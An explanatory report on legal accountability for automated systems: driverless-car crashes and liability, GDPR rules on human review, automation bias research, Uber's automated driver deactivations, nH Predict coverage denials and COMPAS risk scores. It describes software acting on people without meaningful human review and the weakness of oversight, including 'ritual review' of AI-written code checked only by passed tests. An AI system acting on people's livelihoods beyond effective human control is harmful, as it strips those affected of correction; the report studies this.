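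The DMV had gone further with Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it moved towards the kerb. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, though the company could still test with people at the wheel (Electrek, 2023). The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by not disclosing the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors soon gave up on robotaxis, though Cruise might have survived if it had described the crash honestly.

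Cities have much less power than the state, although their police and firefighters have to deal with the cars. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials called for more control after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. A state law signed in September 2026 will introduce local penalties for cars that obstruct emergency operations, but not until July 2028, according to *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (Legal 500, 2026). The penalties apply once a car has been in the way for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

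### The crash in Tempe

Taking away a permit does not help someone a car has already injured, or settle whether anyone committed a crime. Both issues arose after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving test car.

The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, was travelling at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed what the software did:

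| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

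The car first detected her from more than 100 metres away, which left ample room to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing.

Uber's engineers added the one-second pause deliberately, because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the danger, or the person at the wheel time to take over. At that speed the car covered about 19 metres during the pause. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gently, leaving the person at the wheel to handle the emergency. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving,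 so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and intervene. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television talent show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. A camera in the car showed her looking down for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact, took the wheel a fraction of a second before it, and braked afterwards. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

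The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them losing attention when the machine usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The board listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors.

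In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether its design was careless or defective.

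Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She could have prevented the death, and a driver in an ordinary car who behaved the same way would also have deserved blame. But her employer had put her alone in a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and had designed its software to depend on her at the last moment. Criminal law deals much more easily with one person looking at a phone than with an engineering team, none of whose members may have been grossly careless. People seeking compensation do not have to prove that anyone committed a crime, and can claim against the company by other routes.

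### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist. To win in *negligence*, the cyclist must show that someone who owed him a duty of care failed to take reasonable care and so caused his injury. If a person had been driving, the court would compare that person with a reasonably careful driver. With a driverless car, the careless person might be an engineer who skipped a test, a remote assistant or an owner who ignored a warning light.

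The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if he leaves out a precaution for which:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose an extra check for roadworks would cost a company $200,000 a year and remove a 2 per cent yearly chance of a crash causing $20 million of harm. P × L is $400,000, which is more than B, so leaving out the check is negligent. The cyclist would have difficulty estimating P because the company holds the necessary data. Besides money, B can include delays to passengers and crashes in which other drivers run into the back of a more cautious car.

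William Widen and Philip Koopman have suggested a simpler approach, in which courts hold the software to the standard of a careful human driver and make the manufacturer liable for any failure to meet it. On this view, a car that passes a school bus with its lights flashing is careless, just as a human driver would be, whatever its planner calculated. The cyclist would then need evidence about the driving but not about the software.

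*Product liability* depends on whether the product was defective. A badly fitted sensor is a manufacturing defect, which affects one car or one batch. A planner that leaves cyclists too little room is a design defect, which affects the whole fleet. A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Many American states expect someone who alleges a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If the planner uses weighted costs, the cyclist's expert could rerun the scene with a higher weight on collision risk, but would have to answer the company's reply that this weight causes more crashes elsewhere. With an end-to-end model, showing that an alternative works may require retraining the model, which few claimants could afford.

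The European Union has tried to make such claims easier. A 2024 directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect was likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Under *strict liability* in its fullest form, the defendant pays for the harm even if he took every care and the product had no defect. Germany already applies this to the keeper of a vehicle, within limits. Whether it would penalise the makers of safer cars, as critics worry, depends on how many injuries the cars prevent and how often courts find human drivers negligent. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people and courts find the driver negligent in 60 cases. A fleet that causes 80 per cent fewer injuries would injure 20 people. Even if the fleet's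 owner had to pay for all 20, the owner would pay in a third as many cases as the human drivers.

Even then, somebody has to decide whether the car caused the harm. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of them. If the company had to pay whenever one of its cars was involved, it would also be paying for crashes caused by other people's bad driving.

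A successful claim is also worth little if the company has no money to pay it. California therefore requires manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance, a bond for that amount, or proof that they can cover it themselves, according to ETO AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a Florida jury had to divide the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that required him to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

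McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs. Against Tesla, they argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because it worked on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn people of Autopilot's limits. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla blamed him alone, arguing that he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

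On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of nearly $243 million. Tesla said a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, or about $128 million, which would reduce the total to around $170 million. The victims' lawyers replied that the limit was three times the whole $129 million in compensation, which would leave the award unchanged. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would take the case to the federal appeals court.

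The trial also showed how much a case can depend on the manufacturer's records. The victims' lawyers had asked Tesla for the car's data from around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find them. An expert working for the lawyers then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. A family that could not afford such an expert would have gone to court with a weaker case.

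The verdict is a warning to companies that sell driver assistance, but it does not bind other courts. It is also a poor guide to how a jury would treat a car with no driver. The jurors placed two thirds of the fault on a driver who was looking for his phone, and an empty Waymo would have no driver to blame.

### The British approach

Great Britain has tried to settle these matters before driverless cars become common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides which cars count as self-driving and must publish safety principles. These are intended to ensure that such cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer.

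This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Suppose 1,000 drivers cause 10 injury crashes in a year, and 100 bad drivers cause 5 of them. The 900 careful drivers cause the other 5, a rate of about 5.6 per 1,000. A car with a rate of 8 per 1,000 would be safer than the average driver but still fall short of the standard. But the Act gives no method for identifying the careful drivers in crash statistics, so the people who write and apply the principles will have to make that judgement.

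Each approved car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. This settles in advance whom to hold responsible, the question that police faced in San Bruno. If the car makes an illegal U-turn while driving itself, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Companies also commit a crime if they falsify or withhold safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. A taxi with nobody ready to take over also needs a licensed operator.

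In other cars, the person who could take the controls is the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, he is immune from prosecution for how it drives, so he commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. He must still be licensed and sober, insure the car and make sure that children wear seat belts. The immunity ends if the car signals him to take over and he doesn't do so in the time allowed, so the Act is fair to him only if that time is long enough for someone who was reading a book.

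The immunity would have helped neither Vasquez, who was supervising a prototype, nor McGee, whose car needed a driver throughout. Drivers like McGee would benefit more from the Act's ban on marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

An older law, from 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. That dispute is left to the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts.

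Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government announced that small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services could start in spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and that the full system would follow in the second half of 2027. Until the authorisation scheme starts, no motorist can rely on the new immunity.

### Who pays, who explains and who can stop the cars?

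| | Driverless taxi in California | Driver assistance in Florida | Self-driving car under the British Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays an injured person | The company, usually after a settlement or proof of fault or a defect | The driver and the manufacturer, by share of fault | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the manufacturer |
| Who must explain | The manufacturer, to the DMV | Whoever the victim sues, to the court | The authorised entity and any operator, to the regulator |
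| Who can stop the fleet | The DMV, at once if there is an imminent hazard | The federal safety regulator, through a recall | The regulator, by suspending the authorisation |

The British arrangement is the best of these for an injured cyclist, because he can be paid without first working out what went wrong. It may do less to deter bad design if insurers find it too expensive to pursue manufacturers and instead spread the cost over everyone's premiums. Fines are supposed to make up for that, but nobody knows yet how willingly the regulator will impose them.

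A lawsuit like Benavides, the Florida case, can make a company disclose a great deal of information and pay a great deal of money, but the verdict in that case came more than six years after the crash. Tesla kept selling cars with Autopilot throughout that time. Federal regulators did obtain a recall of about two million of them in December 2023, but the cars stayed on the road and a software update changed the warnings to drivers.

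California has the strongest record of stopping driverless cars, and has stopped both Cruise's and Waymo's. It does less to ensure that injured people get an explanation. A company must give the DMV its footage and braking data on request, but the rules do not entitle an injured cyclist to the same material, and he may have to sue to get it.

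## Does a human reviewer keep control of automated decisions?

A driverless car often has to act before anyone can check its choice. A bank, an employer or a benefit office usually has time to have a person review a case first, and European law often requires this. The law assumes that this person will notice when the software is wrong.

### What "solely automated" means

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises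 it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Soon after the GDPR was passed, European data protection authorities said in joint guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm", which is roughly what Dutch grant officers did in the early 1980s. Someone who can change the decision must be meaningfully involved. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the Dutch regulator also wants reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A reviewer who checks a fraud warning using only the data that produced it will probably reach the same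 answer as the software. Ringing the claimant may reveal that an employer sent in the wrong dates.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender had turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her access to her data and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday now says that employers do.

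In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score could itself be the decision. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, and the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score played "a determining role". On a narrower reading, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

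The score may therefore still count as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs every refusal. The CJEU did not say how closely a lender has to follow the score for the ruling to apply. It clearly applies if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but probably not if the bank reads their payslips and refuses 60. The scoring company's legal position depends partly on what its customers do with the score, which the company may not be able to observe.

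### The €825 million fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut off drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

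The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that, according to the Dutch authority, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or if their customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Like Michigan's MiDAS, the system was inferring intent, but a driver may also take a detour because a road is closed or the passenger asks for it.

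Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. The Dutch authority objected that no human had reviewed the decisions before they took effect. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", and Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). A review that starts when a driver complains may reopen his account, but by then he has already lost income, and a driver who does not complain never gets a review. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automatic decisions, which made them harder to dispute.

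Uber has appealed. It denies that it automated permanent deactivations, the most serious finding, and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes all fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. The authority set the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4 per cent. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

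Having staff review a case does not necessarily give humans control of the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered deactivations that Uber said a team in Kraków had investigated. The court found that the team's role appeared to be little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the team members' qualifications.

### Looser rules in Britain, and duties that start in 2027

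The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EU law prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, but British law now permits most of them, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. A company can rely on "legitimate interests" if it tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain a human review. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, these rules do not apply to a decision that had "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether it did must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

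The British approach relies more on people asking for a review, and many people do not know they can. In a survey by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in. The European Commission nevertheless proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

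Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, interpreting its output, and disregarding or reversing that output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The National Law Review notes that a system may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

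Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of the research that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, mostly from medicine, in *Automation bias* (2012). In the trials whose results could be pooled, wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice. Doctors who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 on their own would misjudge about 25 if the software gave them wrong advice. The figure applies only where the software is wrong, so a system that is usually right can still help overall.

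In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

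More experienced reviewers caught more of the planted errors, but even the best group missed more than half. An employer who hires cheap reviewers for difficult cases will probably get results closer to those in the first row.

Newer experiments with language models have had similar results. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9 per cent with correct advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because no group worked without advice, the gap includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm done by bad advice. The error rate was also higher than most hospitals would accept.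 Even so, the training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants of different races for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose the groups at about equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they chose applicants of that race in up to 90 per cent of cases. Professional recruiters might take more care than these online participants, who had no vacancy to fill. But Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

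It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to other advisers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The last group were civil servants, who took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal and may have been unusually wary. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary habit of taking advice, which suggests that replacing the software with a human adviser would not stop reviewers from following bad advice.

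In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared such evidence with 41 government policies and concluded that most of them depend on oversight that people generally cannot provide. He thinks the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system, and the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame when it fails. Michigan's unemployment agency fits his argument, since its staff confirmed or helped to make many of the false fraud findings.

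Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they start. An agency can gather that evidence before it puts a new system into use by running the system on old cases, adding some errors and counting how many its staff notice.

### When people improve on the machine

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but did better than the people by 0.46 when the people were better alone.

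In one of the experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they scored 69 per cent because people overruled the AI when it was right. In another, which involved classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. People who are good at a task can apparently tell better when to trust the machine. This is a difficulty for laws that rely on human review, because organisations mostly buy software for tasks it does better or more cheaply than their staff.

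Reviewers can also help when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score calculated from public records, but they have also heard what the caller said. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later calculated that following the software alone would have made the investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children's families than for white children's. The staff's decisions reduced that gap to 9 points. The smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better, but the staff were clearly doing more than approving scores.

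### More decisions than anyone can read

Even a good reviewer can examine only a limited number of cases. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and ten reviewers can each examine 40, 96 per cent of the decisions go unexamined. Examining all of them would take 250 reviewers. The organisation could instead have the ten reviewers approve every decision, at 1,000 cases each per day. In an eight-hour day, this would cut the time for each case from 12 minutes to about 29 seconds.

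Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe this problem for programmers who must approve software written by AI agents. They use G for the number of decisions produced in a given time and H for the number a person can properly check in that time. A reviewer can understand what he approves as long as G is no greater than H. When G is much greater, he still has to approve each item, but he looks for a sign that it is probably fine, such as passed tests. The records do not reveal this "ritual review", as they call it, because careful and careless approvals leave the same entry.

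Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automatic tests makes matters worse, because reviewers then look at the test results and stop reading the software itself. More tests may reduce reviewers' understanding, but tests that catch real faults can still make the final product safer. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements, and they assume that every item needs its own approval and that managers care more about speed than depth, both of which an organisation can change. The arithmetic still applies to any office where software speeds up decisions and nobody hires more reviewers.

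When a machine makes fewer errors, its reviewers can become worse at catching them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone reviewing automated decisions is in much the same position when only one in a hundred is wrong.

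### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars sent more requests than its remote assistants could promptly handle on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark. The cars correctly treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before moving. Waymo later said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. The company suspended its service that evening.

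A queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, 15 requests come in each minute and hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last to join will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small and would adapt them to its current size. It also began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. This reduced the human role, which was probably right, because a car blocking a junction during a power cut is also dangerous and can hold up a fire engine. But remote assistants had also been the safeguard for unusual situations. Asking them for help works best when few cars need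 it, and a power cut creates hundreds of unusual situations at once.

### nH Predict

In health insurance, delays and mistakes affect people who are often too ill to argue. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his nursing home care, though his family says his doctors thought he still needed it. The family paid for it themselves until he died in July 2023. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota.

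Their complaint concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined staff who did not follow them. If so, staff had the information to disagree with the program but no real authority to do so. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program helps to plan care, and that clinicians decide what to cover under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

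The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials, and that over 90 per cent of the appealed denials were reversed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would look again at the other 9,980. The error rate among those would probably be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even if only one in ten were wrong, 998 patients would wrongly lose their cover, about 55 times as many as would win their appeals.

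In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. The insurer's documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court can examine who made them without reviewing the medical merits of each denial. The ruling did not settle that question. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this type of care had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes at the company may also have contributed to it.

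### Reviews that work better

An organisation that cannot read every decision can read a random sample. In the example of 10,000 decisions a day, suppose that 5 per cent are wrong. A careful check of 400 random cases would find about 20 of the 500 errors. The other 480 would go uncorrected, but the organisation could estimate that its error rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent. Sampling is also good at revealing recurring faults, and would have exposed the one in Robodebt quickly. If a fault affects 1 per cent of cases, there is a 98 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of them, and correcting the software then helps everyone the fault affects.

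Reviewers can also concentrate on decisions where a mistake is most likely or would do most harm. If only 600 of the 10,000 decisions go against the person concerned, ten reviewers can examine two thirds of them. The strongest evidence for directing attention this way comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, this method found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual two readings, with 44 per cent less reading and no significant rise in false alarms. Mistakes are easier to detect in medicine, where a biopsy later shows who was right, than in a benefit office, which may never learn that it refused an honest claimant.

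If a reviewer records his view and his reasons before he sees the score, the score cannot shape them. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants using these methods followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received the advice with an explanation, though they liked the more demanding designs least. But in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a view first were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right. Recording a view first also takes longer, so it suits a sample of cases or serious ones better than a queue of thousands.

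A reviewer also needs to be able to overrule the software without facing extra work or a penalty. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct any error they reported, they accepted more wrong suggestions. An office that requires staff to justify every disagreement with the software in writing, but lets them agree with a click, is likely to get the same result. It could ask for reasons in both cases and stop counting disagreements against its staff.

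Managers can test whether reviewers really control automated decisions by slipping cases with known errors into the queue, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. If reviewers overrule 2 decisions in a batch of 1,000 and a second team finds 50 mistakes in the same batch, the reviewers have little control in practice.

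## How well do machines judge legal cases?

Courts ask software two kinds of question. The first is about facts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime if released, and later events may show whether the answer was right. The second is about what the law requires, such as whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covers a trampoline he sank into a lawn, which no later event can settle. American courts have used programs to make predictions about defendants for decades, but software that can answer the second kind of question in ordinary language is only a few years old.

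### Risk scores in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gives a score from 1 to 10, based on his criminal record and a long questionnaire about matters such as work, friends and family. Race is not one of the questions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a flag:

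| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made the program, both had correct figures. ProPublica called the program biased because of the first two rows, while Northpointe pointed to the third, which shows that a flag meant much the same for both groups.

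The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that such a conflict is a matter of arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

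Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those a program flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the program misses 35 per cent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 325 of them. Since these make up 60 per cent of everyone it flags, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 43 per cent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program flags 195 of them, along with 130 of the 700 who do not reoffend, or 19 per cent. Even with the same PPV and FNR in both groups, people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

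The developers could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 19 per cent while keeping PPV at 0.6, but the program would miss 72 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35. No program can equalise all three measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly, so someone has to choose between them. A judge may want a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about his chance of being wrongly flagged. Legislatures have rarely said which should count for more. The value of p is also open to dispute, because arrest data, like fraud data, partly reflect where officials looked.

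### State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had seen a COMPAS report that rated Loomis a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its maker, Northpointe, kept the weights secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the personal information used in the report and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court said that judges must not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that the score describes groups rather than individuals.

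A judge may therefore consider the score but must not let it determine the sentence, and it is hard to tell whether a judge has complied. Evidence on automation bias gives some reason to doubt that judges do. The secrecy around COMPAS may also have protected little of value. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time on the Broward data, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did just as well.

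### Would a program make better bail decisions?

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known argument for prediction in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In New York City, judges deciding on bail were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. The researchers trained a model on several hundred thousand past cases and estimated that using its predictions could cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 per cent with no rise in missed dates.

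A model's predictions about defendants are hard to test because nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done if released. If a judge jailed a man because he was drunk and threatening in court, he may have been a worse risk than a man she released whose file may look much the same. A model that learns only from released defendants could wrongly treat him as safe.

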